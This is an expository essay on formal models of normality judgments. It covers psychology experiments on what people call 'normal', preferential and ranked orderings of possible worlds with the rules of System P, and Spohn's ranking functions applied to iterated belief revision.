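# Normality Orderings and Ranking Functions as Models of Ordinary Judgments of Abnormality

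## What do people mean when they call something abnormal?

People use a standard of normality to sort situations into the ordinary and the exceptional. They rely on it to fill in what they haven't been told, to say what caused an accident, and to decide who is responsible for it. Philosophers and logicians have built two formal models of this standard. A normality ordering specifies, for any two ways the world could be, whether the first is at least as normal as the second. A ranking function, introduced by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, assigns each way the world could be a whole number, with 0 for the least surprising and higher numbers for the more surprising. Both models start from ordinary judgments, which are less uniform than the single word "abnormal" suggests.

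Snow in Cairo is abnormal because it hardly ever falls there. An employee who stays at home without the doctor's note her company requires does something abnormal because she breaks a rule, even if half her colleagues do the same. A car engine that stalls at every junction is abnormal because it fails to do what engines are for. Something can be abnormal in one of these senses and normal in another. In *Back to 'normal'* (2025), the philosopher Roberto Keller imagines a place where running the red light is ordinary, because most drivers do it, but still not all right.

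### Default, typical, normal

In *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2018), the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock distinguish three notions that people conflate in everyday talk. One is the default, an assumption about what is true when no further information is available. Someone who learns only that Tweety is a bird will conclude that Tweety flies, and will drop that conclusion on hearing that Tweety is a penguin. Logicians call such an inference defeasible.

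"Typical" adds something to frequency. Birds typically fly in the sense that most of them do and also that flight is characteristic of the kind. (Most wild birds probably carry mites too, but few people would offer that as a description of what birds are like.)

"Normal" can be descriptive or prescriptive. In the descriptive sense, a thing is normal when it is at or near the statistical mean or the most common value. In the prescriptive sense, it is normal when it conforms to a norm, which may come from morality, statutes, company policies or standards of proper functioning. These sources can differ, since people can morally condemn a lie that no law forbids. Halpern and Hitchcock include standards of proper functioning because people speak of how a heart or an engine is supposed to work. A misfiring engine falls short of such a standard, though not a moral one.

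Halpern and Hitchcock argue that one word covers defaults, rules and frequencies because these notions reinforce each other. A default serves people well only to the extent that it matches what usually happens. Rules and frequencies are more loosely connected, since a majority can break a rule, but people are poor at explicit statistics and often reason from a script of how a situation ought to go. Substituting one sense for another can do harm. Less than a hundred years ago, schools often forced left-handed pupils to write with their right hands. Halpern and Hitchcock read this as a bad inference from "most people write with the right hand" to "it is wrong to write with the left", and they take the ease of that inference as a sign of how naturally people move from one sense to the other.

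Scientists had to work to separate the statistical sense of "normal" from the evaluative one. *The Average Isn't Normal*, by the historian Henry Cowles and the philosopher Joshua Knobe, traces that effort. For nineteenth-century physicians, "the normal state" was the healthy one, and its opposite was the pathological. The bell curve began with Laplace and Gauss as a plot of errors in observation, and Francis Galton and others later treated it as a pattern in people themselves. By 1900 "normal" could mean merely "average", so a normal heart in some populations might pump poorly. The older meaning is still in use, as when a patient asks a doctor "is this normal?" to find out whether something is healthy rather than how common it is.

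### The ordinary concept in experiments

The left-handed pupils show that people slide between the senses. They do not show whether people confuse two ideas or work with a single blended one. Bear and Knobe (2017), in *Normality*, ran four studies on that question. In the first, 92 online participants gave figures for twenty everyday quantities. Roughly a third of them guessed the average amount, a third gave the ideal amount and a third gave the normal amount, so nobody answered more than one kind of question. The mean answers for six of the quantities were these:

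| Quantity | Average | Ideal | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television per day | 4.00 | 2.34 | 3.03 |
| Hours of exercise per week | 5.37 | 7.31 | 6.77 |
| Lies told per week | 24.25 | 2.75 | 8.43 |
| Servings of vegetables per month | 34.81 | 67.67 | 51.97 |
| Books read per year | 10.07 | 26.15 | 9.90 |
| Minutes a doctor runs late | 17.78 | 3.97 | 18.47 |

For fourteen of the twenty quantities, the normal amount fell between the average and the ideal, compared with about a third expected by chance. The exceptions include the last two rows. People thought it would be good to read 26 books a year, but this did not raise the number they called normal. Overall, the average predicted the normal amount more strongly than the ideal did, with coefficients of 0.70 and 0.33 in a regression on the logarithms of the mean answers. Bear and Knobe chose quantities for which they expected the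 average and the ideal to differ, so the fourteen-in-twenty result describes their list and is not an estimate for everyday life.

The result might still be a quirk of the word "normal", so the next two studies left it out. In one, 101 people rated amounts as small or large, and Bear and Knobe calculated the amount that counted as neither. For television this was 3.83 hours, slightly below the supposed average, but across the twenty quantities the ideal barely mattered (a coefficient of 0.04, against 0.97 for the average). The effect was much clearer in the other study, where over five hundred people rated 48 short descriptions, of dogs, salads, hospitals and so on, for how average, how ideal or how good an example of the category each was. Averageness alone accounted for half of the variation in how prototypical the descriptions seemed, and adding idealness raised this to 87 per cent. The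 grandmother rated most average loved her grandchildren but sometimes got grumpy and wanted to be alone. People rated a sweeter one, who knitted and told stories, as less average but more prototypical.

The fourth study is the best evidence that values shape the judgment, because Bear and Knobe controlled what people learned. They invented a hunting tool, the "stagnar", and showed 302 people a hundred of them for a second each, with a letter grade for how well each one hunted. Some participants saw mostly short stagnars and others mostly long ones, and the best length was set at random for each person. Each participant then set a slider to the length of a normal stagnar or, in a control group, an average one. Both the average and the ideal influenced the "normal" settings. In the control group, the ideal pushed answers slightly away from itself, so the grades had not simply distorted people's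 memory of the lengths. But only 47 per cent of the "normal" settings lay between the average and the ideal, and the two factors together explained just 15 per cent of the variation.

No independent team seems to have repeated the television study, and later support comes from related measures. In *What Comes to Mind?*, which shares authors with that study, the amounts people thought of first also fell between what they considered average and what they considered ideal. *The Development of the "First Thing That Comes to Mind"* (2025) found a limit to this effect. Adults' first thoughts about a fictional tool leaned towards the better lengths when they heard which lengths were better, but the lean disappeared, for both adults and children, when they heard only which lengths were worse. In *Normality and the Ordinary Concept of Disease* (2026), which reports two preregistered experiments, whether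 people called a condition a disease depended on both how common it was and whether it was good or bad. The effect of frequency vanished once the analysis controlled for how normal people found the condition, as one would expect if frequency affects the concept of disease through normality.

### One sense or two?

The television result doesn't show that individuals blend the average and the ideal. If half the people in a group take "normal" to mean average and the other half take it to mean ideal, the group's mean will fall in between even though no one has a blended idea. In *Normality*, Wysocki (2024) ran four experiments to address this problem. The first two confirmed that judgments of normality vary with how frequent and how good people think a thing is, and that manipulating either one changes the judgments. In the third, participants saw scenarios one after another and could contrast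 them, and only frequency affected their judgments. In the fourth, participants judged each scenario in isolation, and both frequency and goodness influenced the same individual, though people who were more sensitive to one were less sensitive to the other.

So the blend is real, at least when people judge cases in isolation. The third experiment poses a problem for formal models, because a normality ordering consists of comparisons. If putting cases side by side makes people set their values aside, a researcher who asks for comparisons could get a different ordering from one who infers it from judgments of single cases.

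Philosophers have argued about the same question using sentences instead of scenarios. Bebb (2021), in *A New Normal for Accounts of Causation*, complains that theorists who use normality to explain causal judgment rarely analyse normality itself, and he argues that "normal" has a single sense. In a later article he applied a standard test for ambiguity, which uses a word once to carry both supposed meanings. If Alba owns a baseball bat and Cassie owns the flying mammal, saying that they both own a bat sounds like a joke, so "bat" has two meanings. But if Brian drives a car with four wheels and Diane never exceeds the speed limit, calling them both normal drivers doesn't sound like a joke to Bebb, and he concludes that nobody has given a reason to think "normal" has two senses.

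Keller does hear a joke, and hears it more clearly when Diane's good conduct comes first and Brian's four wheels second. He grants that such impressions are hard to settle. His better argument is that other words have the same double meaning. A "regular" or "standard" procedure may be the usual one or the correct one, and "law" applies to both the tides and the traffic code. Keller thinks this is because regularities and rules are both patterns, which people tend to follow in the first case and ought to follow in the second. If he is right, the double meaning recurs for a reason, and the case for two senses does not depend on whether people hear a joke. But this case is hard to reconcile with Wysocki's fourth experiment, in which individual people weighed frequency and goodness together. Both sets of evidence might fit if "normal" has two related meanings that people readily mix, but neither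 side has shown this.

Halpern and Hitchcock can leave the dispute open because their framework allows any of these considerations to help decide which situations count as more normal. But they insist that the choice is open to criticism. For example, a lawyer who relies on a norm to argue that a defendant did or did not cause some harm has to defend that norm.

### From odd features to whole situations

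Calling something abnormal also affects which alternatives people imagine. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller observed in 1986 that when people imagine an event not happening, they are more likely to change something exceptional that led to it than something routine. Suppose a woman who usually drives home by the main road takes the coast road one evening and another car hits her. People readily think "If only she had gone the usual way," but not "If only the coast road had never existed," although that would have saved her too. This observation matters for causal judgment, and it also indicates that people are comparing the evening as it went with a whole other evening in which the odd thing did not happen.

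To model such comparisons, a theorist needs a way to list the alternatives. *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (Halpern and Hitchcock 2012) uses possible worlds for this. A possible world gives one value to each variable the theorist has chosen, and it is a complete description of a situation only relative to those variables. For example, three yes/no variables for whether Tweety is a bird, is a penguin, and flies yield eight worlds.

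| World | Bird | Penguin | Flies | For example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes | a healthy sparrow |
| 2 | yes | no | no | a sparrow with a broken wing |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | an ordinary penguin |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | a flying penguin |
| 5 | no | no | yes | a bat |
| 6 | no | no | no | a dog |
| 7 | no | yes | yes | a flying penguin that is not a bird |
| 8 | no | yes | no | a flightless penguin that is not a bird |

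Worlds 7 and 8 belong on the list even though they conflict with zoology, because a world is a combination of answers. Halpern and Hitchcock allow worlds that break the rules by which a model's variables depend on each other. For example, if a dropped match is enough to start a forest fire under those rules, there can still be a world in which a match is dropped and no fire follows. Each further yes/no question doubles the list, so *n* questions give 2<sup>*n*</sup> worlds. A doctor who asks five such questions, about a patient's headaches, stress, constricted blood vessels, aspirin and head injuries, has 32 worlds.

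Tweety's eight worlds are enough to show what a model must do. It must compare whole worlds, since "does not fly" has no fixed degree of abnormality and is abnormal in world 2 but expected in world 3. It must also allow exceptions, because someone who thinks that birds normally fly still accepts that worlds 2 and 3 are possible. When she learns that Tweety is a bird, worlds 1 to 4 remain, and she picks world 1 as the most normal. When she learns that Tweety is a penguin, only worlds 3 and 4 remain, and she picks world 3. She has changed her conclusion about whether Tweety flies without changing how she ranks the worlds by normality.

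The model also has to leave some worlds unranked against each other. A sparrow with a broken wing falls short of a standard of functioning, while a healthy penguin lacks something characteristic of birds, and it is hard to say which is less normal. Halpern and Hitchcock expect such cases wherever different kinds of normality are in play, and they allow the two worlds to be incomparable. This differs from calling the worlds equally normal, which requires comparing them and judging them tied. A person who finds them incomparable is not prepared to rank them at all.

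## How can an ordering of possible worlds represent what is normal?

A normality ordering is a relation between possible worlds, "is at least as normal as", written ≽. The relation must be reflexive, meaning that every world is at least as normal as itself, and transitive, meaning that if *u* ≽ *v* and *v* ≽ *w*, then *u* ≽ *w*. A relation with these two properties is a preorder, and it is partial if it may leave some pairs of worlds unrelated. How two different worlds *u* and *v* compare depends on whether the relation holds between them in one direction, in both or in neither.

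| Which holds? | Name | Example of *u* and *v* |
|---|---|---|
| *u* ≽ *v* only | *u* is strictly more normal (*u* ≻ *v*) | a healthy sparrow that flies; a sparrow with a broken wing |
| both *u* ≽ *v* and *v* ≽ *u* | equally normal (*u* ≡ *v*) | a coin lands heads; it lands tails |
| neither | incomparable | a sparrow with a broken wing; a healthy penguin |

Comparing two worlds with a third can show whether they are tied or incomparable. A coin that lands on its edge is less normal than one that lands heads, and because heads and tails tie, it is also less normal than one that lands tails. Suppose instead that a sparrow with a broken wing and a healthy penguin are incomparable. A sparrow with a broken wing and only one leg is less normal than the first sparrow, but it doesn't follow that it is less normal than the penguin. Most of the trouble with partial orderings arises because a comparison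 with one of two incomparable worlds need not hold for the other.

### From the ordering to "normally"

An ordering of worlds gives a truth condition for claims about what normally happens. "If A, normally B", which can be written A ⇒ B, is true when B holds in all the most normal A-worlds. An A-world is a world in which A is true, and it is one of the most normal if no other A-world is strictly more normal. The computer scientist Yoav Shoham proposed this condition in the 1980s, and Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor worked out its logic in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics* (1990).

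The bird worlds illustrate the condition. Kraus and colleagues remove worlds that break a rule without exceptions, so "penguins are birds" eliminates the two worlds with penguins that are not birds. Suppose someone ranks the healthy sparrow as the most normal of the four bird worlds and the flying penguin as the least. She places the sparrow with a broken wing and the ordinary penguin between them, without comparing those two. Her ordering makes "birds normally fly" and "penguins normally don't fly" both true, so she reverses her conclusion about Tweety when she learns that Tweety is a penguin.

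The reversal could not happen in classical logic, where a conclusion has to hold in every world that fits the premises. Adding a premise only removes worlds, so the conclusion still holds in those that remain. A conclusion about what is normally true has to hold only in the most normal worlds that fit the premises. Adding "Tweety is a penguin" removes the one world that supported "Tweety flies", and a world lower in the ordering takes its place. Logicians call such reasoning nonmonotonic because adding a premise can invalidate an earlier conclusion.

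The position of "normally" in the sentence also matters. "Birds are normally such that, if they are penguins, they fly" is trivially true in this ordering because the most normal bird is not a penguin, but "If a bird is a penguin, it normally flies" is false. Kraus and colleagues use this contrast to argue that "normally" has to connect two statements, a condition and a conclusion, because attaching it to a single statement loses the difference.

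### The rules of System P

Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor then asked which patterns of reasoning are valid for every ordering. Their answer, System P (for "preferential"), consists of six rules. The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not".

| Rule | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | A ⇒ A | If A, then normally A. |
| Left logical equivalence | If A and B are logically equivalent and A ⇒ C, then B ⇒ C | Rewording the condition changes nothing. |
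| Right weakening | If B logically implies C and A ⇒ B, then A ⇒ C | Whatever follows from an expected conclusion is also expected. |
| And | If A ⇒ B and A ⇒ C, then A ⇒ B ∧ C | Two expected conclusions are expected together. |
| Or | If A ⇒ C and B ⇒ C, then A ∨ B ⇒ C | What is expected in each of two cases is expected when at least one of them holds. |
| Cautious monotonicity | If A ⇒ B and A ⇒ C, then A ∧ B ⇒ C | Learning something expected leaves other expectations in place. |

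Cautious monotonicity keeps a little of the stability of classical logic. Someone who expects rain tonight, and expects the horse Fireball to win tomorrow, should still expect Fireball to win if it does rain. This is because it rains in all the worlds she ranks as most normal, so those same worlds remain the most normal when she discards the dry ones.

The rule Or is more open to challenge. By this rule, if the party will normally be great when John comes, and normally great when Cathy comes, it will normally be great when at least one of them does. The rule appears to fail when "if A" means "if all I know is A". Someone who knows that the money is in the safe has normally looked inside, and so has someone who knows that it isn't. But everyone knows, without looking, that the money is either in the safe or not. Kraus and colleagues reply that such examples tacitly add the words "I know that".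 Once these are written out, the rule implies only that someone who knows that the money is in the safe, or knows that it isn't, has normally looked inside, which is correct.

Some tempting rules are missing from the list. Chaining is one: penguins are birds and birds normally fly, but penguins normally don't. Contraposition, the step from "if A, normally B" to "if not B, normally not A", looks more innocent, but it brings the penguin problem back in three moves:

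1. From "birds normally fly", contraposition gives "what doesn't fly is normally not a bird".
2. Whatever is not a bird is not a bird that is also a penguin, so right weakening gives "what doesn't fly is normally not a penguin bird".
3. Contraposition again gives "penguin birds normally fly".

System P is still strong enough to settle which of two conflicting defaults takes priority. Suppose someone accepts that penguins are normally birds, that penguins normally don't fly, and that birds normally do. It follows that birds are normally not penguins. If one of the most normal bird worlds contained a penguin, the penguin would fly, as birds normally do. But in the most normal penguin worlds, the penguin is a bird that doesn't fly, so one of those would be a more normal bird world, which is a contradiction. The penguin default therefore takes priority over the bird default without an added rule.

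The main theorem of Kraus and colleagues is a representation result. Every normality ordering produces "normally" statements that obey all six rules, and for any collection of such statements that obeys the rules, some ordering produces exactly those statements. Any further rule of the form "from these statements, infer that one" therefore either follows from the six or fails in some ordering.

The theorem needs two provisos. With infinitely many worlds, a condition called smoothness has to exclude some endless chains of ever more normal worlds. The same world may also have to occupy several places in the ordering. Suppose world *x* should count among the most normal worlds when only one of *u* and *v* is possible, but not when both are. A single copy of *x* cannot behave like this, because if either *u* or *v* is more normal than *x*, that world alone is enough to exclude it. Two copies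 can, if one ranks below *u* and the other below *v*. Shoham's earlier models had no such copies, and the theorem fails without them. Kraus and colleagues study the rules and use the orderings as a tool for doing so, so the theorem is no evidence that people who reason by these rules mentally represent an ordering.

### Rational monotonicity and ranked orderings

Cautious monotonicity lets a reasoner keep a conclusion when she learns something she expected. Often, though, she learns something she had no expectation about. Suppose she thinks the party will normally be great and has no view on whether Peter will come. Lehmann and Magidor (1992) argue in *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?* that if she hears he is coming, she must still expect a great party. Under their rule, rational monotonicity, if A ⇒ C holds and A ⇒ ¬B does not, then A ∧ B ⇒ C. A reasoner therefore gives up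 a conclusion only on learning something whose opposite she expected. If she thinks Peter's presence might well spoil the party, she should also think that he will normally stay away.

This rule doesn't hold in every partial ordering. Lehmann and Magidor credit the logician David Makinson with a counterexample that needs only three worlds. These could be three possible states of a forest where either a dropped match or a lightning strike is enough to start a fire.

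| World | Dropped match | Lightning | Fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w*<sub>1</sub> | yes | no | yes |
| *w*<sub>2</sub> | yes | no | no |
| *w*<sub>3</sub> | no | yes | yes |

Suppose *w*<sub>1</sub> is more normal than *w*<sub>2</sub>, because dropped matches start fires in this forest, and *w*<sub>3</sub> is incomparable to both. Let A be the statement that one of these three worlds is actual. Let B be "no match started a fire", which is true in *w*<sub>2</sub> and *w*<sub>3</sub>, and let C be "there was a fire", which is true in *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>3</sub>.

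Given A, the most normal worlds are *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>3</sub>. There is a fire in both, so A ⇒ C. B is true in *w*<sub>3</sub>, so A ⇒ ¬B is false, and the conditions of the rule are met. But learning B eliminates *w*<sub>1</sub>, the only world that was more normal than *w*<sub>2</sub>. This leaves *w*<sub>2</sub> and *w*<sub>3</sub> both among the most normal worlds. There is no fire in *w*<sub>2</sub>, so A ∧ B ⇒ C is false.

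The failure disappears once *w*<sub>3</sub> is ranked relative to *w*<sub>1</sub>. If *w*<sub>3</sub> is at least as normal as *w*<sub>1</sub>, then it is also more normal than *w*<sub>2</sub>, and after the news about the match the reasoner still expects a fire, started by lightning. If *w*<sub>3</sub> is less normal than *w*<sub>1</sub>, then *w*<sub>1</sub> alone was at the top, so she expected a match to have started a fire. The news contradicts that expectation, and the rule does not apply.

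A ranked ordering sorts all the worlds into levels. Worlds on the same level tie, and each is more normal than every world on the levels below. Equivalently, whenever *u* ≻ *w*, any third world *v* is either less normal than *u* or more normal than *w*. In the matching representation theorem, Lehmann and Magidor proved that a collection of "normally" statements obeys System P and rational monotonicity exactly when some ranked ordering produces it.

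### Building an ordering from typical values

Nobody writes down a full ordering world by world. Eight worlds can be ordered in 40,320 ways, even without counting orders with ties or gaps. For the doctor with five questions about a headache, Halpern and Hitchcock put the number at about 2.6 × 10<sup>35</sup>. If people are to use such orderings, they must generate them from something smaller.

Halpern and Hitchcock start from the typical values of individual variables. One world is more normal than another if at least one variable takes a more typical value in it and no variable takes a less typical one. If each world is more typical than the other in some respect, the two are incomparable, unless there is a special reason to rank them. They also assume that variables typically depend on each other in the way the causal rules describe.

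In the forest, it is typical that there is no lightning, that no one drops a match, and that there is a fire if and only if there is something to start one. No two of the eight worlds depart from these conditions in the same way.

| Lightning | Match | Fire | Departures from what is typical |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | none |
| yes | no | yes | lightning |
| no | yes | yes | match |
| no | no | yes | fire without a source |
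| yes | yes | yes | lightning, match |
| yes | no | no | lightning, source without a fire |
| no | yes | no | match, source without a fire |
| yes | yes | no | lightning, match, source without a fire |

The two oddities about the fire count as the same departure, because in both the fire fails to follow its causes. One world is more normal than another when its departures are a proper subset of the other's. Three judgments about typical values order 19 of the 28 pairs of worlds and leave nine incomparable. They also reproduce the ordering in Makinson's counterexample, where *w*<sub>1</sub>'s only departure is the match, *w*<sub>2</sub>'s departures are the match and the missing fire, and *w*<sub>3</sub>'s only departure is the lightning. So the rule for building orderings naturally produces cases in which rational monotonicity fails.

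A theorist can add comparisons between variables. If arson is more atypical than lightning, perhaps because it is illegal and wrong rather than because it is rarer, then a world with a fire started by lightning is more normal than one with a fire started by an arsonist. Without such additions, the rule leaves many worlds unranked. For example, a world with a meteorite strike and a world with a slightly late bus are incomparable, though most people would readily rank them. Halpern and Hitchcock treat values of different variables as incomparable by default, so an unranked pair may mean either that the theorist judged the two worlds incomparable or that the theorist did not specify a comparison.

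Other methods make any two worlds comparable. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) uses a method that Lehmann published in 1995, which starts from "normally" statements rather than typical values. The method first treats the statements as if they had no exceptions. If penguins are always birds, penguins never fly and birds always fly, there can be no penguins, so the method classes the statements about penguins as exceptional. It then compares worlds by how many exceptional statements they violate and, if those numbers are equal, by how many ordinary ones they violate. The sparrow with a broken wing and the ordinary penguin each violate only "birds fly", so under this method they tie instead of being incomparable.

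### Should every two worlds be comparable?

Lehmann and Magidor's main argument for ranked orderings concerns irrelevant information. From "birds normally fly", people readily infer that male birds normally fly. System P does not allow this inference, because some partial ordering makes the first statement true and the second false. Rational monotonicity allows it, unless one also thinks that birds are normally not male.

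Lehmann and Magidor proved a result that weakens this argument. For any set of "normally" statements, the conclusions that hold in every ranked ordering that fits them are the same as those that hold in every partial ordering that fits them. Someone who accepts only that birds normally fly has not accepted anything about whether birds are normally male, and some ranked orderings put male birds among the exceptions. To conclude that male birds normally fly, one has to select a particular ranked ordering. Lehmann and Magidor's rational closure is a method for doing this, but under it an exceptional class such as penguins does not inherit even the ordinary traits of birds that have nothing to do with flight.

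A second argument comes from theories of belief change. The standard theory, which Huber's *Ranking Theory* traces to Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, orders a person's beliefs by how reluctant she is to give them up. If she gives up a conjunction, she must give up at least one of its parts, so she cannot hold both parts more firmly than the whole. Together with the other postulates, this implies that any two beliefs are comparable. If she gives up both parts, the theory treats them as tied.

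The philosopher Robert Stalnaker objects to that last step. His counterexample is described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Stalnaker’s Counter-Example to Rational Monotony*. Someone believes that Verdi was Italian and that Bizet and Satie were French. She learns that Verdi and Bizet were compatriots. She suspends judgment about whether both were Italian or both were French, but she still thinks Satie was French. Then she learns that Verdi and Satie were compatriots too, which doesn't contradict anything she believed. Rational monotonicity requires her to keep believing that Satie was French, and so to conclude that all three were. Stalnaker thinks she may reasonably leave open whether all three were French or all three Italian.

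These worlds have the same structure as the forest ones. The world with only Satie French is more normal than the world with all three Italian, since both depart from her original beliefs about Bizet, and the second also departs from them about Satie. The world with all three French departs from them about Verdi instead, and she may find it incomparable to both. A defender of ranked orderings has to say that when she suspended judgment, she treated an Italian Bizet and a French Verdi as exactly equally abnormal, so that an Italian Bizet together with an Italian Satie is more abnormal than a French Verdi. Some people will find that sensible, since two of her three beliefs pointed to France, but suspending judgment between two possibilities does not seem to commit anyone to a tie that any further departure would break.

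Partial orderings also have a drawback. Halpern (2014), in *Defining Relative Likelihood in Partially-Ordered Preferential Structures*, notes that the philosopher David Lewis, who used orderings of worlds to analyse "what if" statements, assumed that every two worlds are comparable. Two natural ways of extending the comparison from single worlds to sets of worlds agree under that assumption but can differ without it, so a theorist who drops it has to choose between them.

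Full comparability may not be enough to secure rational monotonicity. On Goodman and Salow's account in *Belief revision normalized*, a rational person rules out a possibility only if her evidence excludes it or if it is *sufficiently* less normal than some other possibility her evidence leaves open. Suppose a train journey normally takes 30 minutes, 35 minutes is a little less normal, 40 is a little less normal again, and only the gap between 30 and 40 is large enough to matter. A friend waiting at the station rules out 40 minutes. She then learns that the journey took more than 30, which she had not ruled out. Only 35 and 40 remain, and the gap between them is too small for her to keep ruling out 40. All three journeys are comparable, yet she has lost a conclusion by learning something whose opposite she did not believe, which violates rational monotonicity. Ranking every world therefore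 secures rational monotonicity only if every difference in normality counts.

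## What does a ranking function add to an ordering?

A ranked ordering sorts worlds into levels without measuring the distance between levels. A ranking function numbers the levels and may skip numbers, so a gap of five can count for more than a gap of one. Spohn introduced these functions in *Ordinal Conditional Functions* (1988) to model what a person believes. He read a world's number as the degree to which she disbelieves that it is the actual one. The computer scientists Moisés Goldszmidt and Judea Pearl began calling them ranking functions in 1996, and Spohn adopted the name. The numbers can also grade how abnormal worlds are, but the mathematics is easiest to follow as a theory of belief.

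### Ranks and their laws

A ranking function, written κ, gives each world a whole number from 0 upward, and at least one world must get 0. The worlds at 0 are the ones the person does not disbelieve at all. A proposition is treated as the set of worlds in which it is true, and its rank is the lowest rank among those worlds. Spohn compares a proposition to a team in a race that does as well as its best member. A contradiction is true in no world, so it gets infinite rank.

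Suppose two hosts have each invited Ann and Bob to dinner, and each expects both guests to come.

| Who comes | First host's ranks | Second host's ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Ann and Bob | 0 | 0 |
| only Ann | 1 | 2 |
| only Bob | 2 | 3 |
| neither | 4 | 4 |

The first host ranks the two worlds where Bob stays away 1 and 4, so for her "Bob stays away" has rank 1. A person believes a proposition when its negation has a rank above 0. The first host therefore believes that Bob will come, with firmness 1, and that Ann will come, with firmness 2. A proposition can have rank 0 without being believed, because its negation may also have rank 0, and then the person has no view. They cannot both have ranks above 0, because some world has rank 0 and either the proposition or its negation is true there.

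Someone who believes two propositions in this sense also believes their conjunction. The rank of "Ann or Bob stays away" is the lower of the ranks of "Ann stays away" and "Bob stays away", so if both are above 0, it is too. Huber points out that this still holds if belief requires the negation to rank above a higher threshold, such as 3.

The rank of B on the supposition that A is true is a difference:

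κ(B | A) = κ(A ∧ B) − κ(A)

"If A, normally B" corresponds to κ(¬B | A) > 0, which means that every A-world without B ranks higher than the lowest-ranked A-worlds. This depends only on the order of the worlds, so the two hosts accept exactly the same statements of this form.

The two hosts disagree about whether Ann's absence is a reason to expect Bob. For Spohn, A is a reason for B if a person holds B more firmly supposing A than supposing not-A. For the first host, Bob's absence has a conditional rank of 4 − 2 = 2 if Ann stays away and 1 − 0 = 1 if she comes, so her absence is a reason to expect him, perhaps because they have quarrelled. For the second host, the conditional ranks are 4 − 3 = 1 and 2 − 0 = 2, so her absence is a reason to doubt that he will come, perhaps because they share a car. Ann's coming and Bob's coming would be independent if the rank of "neither" were exactly the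 sum of the two ranks above it (3 for the first host, 5 for the second). Both hosts order the four worlds in the same way, so the ordering cannot express any of this.

Few people grade worlds one by one. In *Ranking Functions and Rankings on Languages*, Huber says he firmly disbelieves that a bottle of Schilcher, an Austrian wine, costs less than a euro, though he doesn't know enough about wine to list the possibilities. He proved that one can start from ranks for sentences instead. If these obey the ranking laws, some ranking of worlds produces them, and there is a unique smallest one. This smallest ranking may have to give some worlds infinite rank even when every consistent sentence has a finite rank.

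### The second piece of news

Spohn needed the distances to solve a problem about changing one's mind more than once. In Huber's example, a woman called Sophia believes on Monday that it will rain on Tuesday, that Wednesday will be sunny, and that weather forecasts are always right. She then hears a forecast of rain for both days, so she has to give up either her belief about Wednesday or her faith in forecasts. Her ordering of worlds determines which. Because she trusts forecasts more than her hunch about Wednesday, it rains on both days in the least disbelieved worlds with such a forecast, and she now expects rain on both days.

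Tuesday turns out dry. Either forecasts are sometimes wrong or Sophia misheard this one. Her ordering on Monday described her beliefs before the forecast. The rule she has just used gave her new beliefs but no new ordering, so she has no current ordering to use for the second change. The table lists the main worlds with Huber's ranks for Monday and, in the last two columns, the ranks that follow from Spohn's rule.

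| Tuesday | Wednesday | Rain forecast? | Forecasts always right? | Monday | After the forecast | After a dry Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rain | sunny | no | yes | 0 | 13 | 26 |
| rain | not sunny | no | yes | 1 | 14 | 27 |
| rain | not sunny | yes | yes | 2 | 0 | 13 |
| dry | either | no | yes | 5 | 18 | 11 |
| rain | sunny | no | no | 7 | 20 | 33 |
| rain | not sunny | yes | no | 8 | 6 | 19 |
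| dry | sunny | yes | no | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| dry | not sunny | yes | no | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| rain | sunny | yes | no | 10 | 8 | 21 |

(Three further worlds start at rank 20 and never come near the top. Another three have infinite rank, because in them forecasts are always right and yet this one is wrong.)

Spohn first tried to use the order alone. One proposal puts every world that fits the news above every world that does not, and otherwise keeps the order unchanged. Every world with a rain forecast then comes before every world without one. When Tuesday is dry, the best remaining world is the one with Monday rank 9, and Sophia concludes that forecasts are not always right. Another proposal moves only the best world that fits the news to the top, here the one with Monday rank 2. The best dry worlds are then those with Monday rank 5, and Sophia concludes that she misheard.

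The two proposals therefore give opposite answers, regardless of how clearly Sophia heard the forecast. Spohn objects that the first has her accept news too firmly, since even the most far-fetched world that fits the news beats the most plausible world that does not, and that the second has her accept it too weakly and drop it at the first difficulty. Under both, she generally cannot recover the old ordering if the news turns out to be a mistake, and two unrelated pieces of news can have different effects depending on which comes first. Adnan Darwiche and Pearl later proposed constraints on repeated revision, for example that news should not disturb the order among the worlds that fit it, but both proposals satisfy these constraints.

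Spohn concluded that news has to come with a degree of firmness, *n*, and that the levels have to be able to stand empty. A person who accepts A with firmness *n* changes her ranks as follows:

- A world in which A is true gets the new rank κ(*w*) − κ(A).
- A world in which A is false gets the new rank κ(*w*) − κ(¬A) + *n*.

The distances among the worlds where A is true stay the same, as do the distances among the worlds where A is false, and only the distance between the two groups changes.

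Sophia accepts the forecast with firmness 13. On Monday the best world with a rain forecast had rank 2, so the ranks of all worlds with a rain forecast fall by 2. The best world without one had rank 0, so the ranks of all worlds without one rise by 13. She now expects rain on both days and still trusts forecasts, but with firmness 6 instead of 7. On Tuesday she accepts, again with firmness 13, that the day is dry. The best dry world had rank 7 before this, so the ranks of the dry worlds fall by 7 and those of the rainy worlds rise by 13. The only world at rank 0 has a dry Tuesday, a sunny Wednesday, a forecast of rain and fallible forecasts. So she no longer trusts forecasts and again believes that Wednesday will be sunny.

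This result depends on how firmly she accepted the forecast. If she had accepted it with firmness 1, the dry worlds without a rain forecast would have gone from 5 to 6 and remained less abnormal than the dry world with one, at 7, so on seeing the dry Tuesday she would have concluded that she misheard. With firmness 2 the two explanations tie, and with anything higher she concludes that the forecasters were wrong.

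The distances on Monday also matter. Suppose the firmness is 2, and the dry worlds without a rain forecast start at 4 or 6 instead of 5. The order of the worlds is the same in all three cases, but with 4 she decides that she misheard, with 5 she is undecided, and with 6 she gives up on forecasts.

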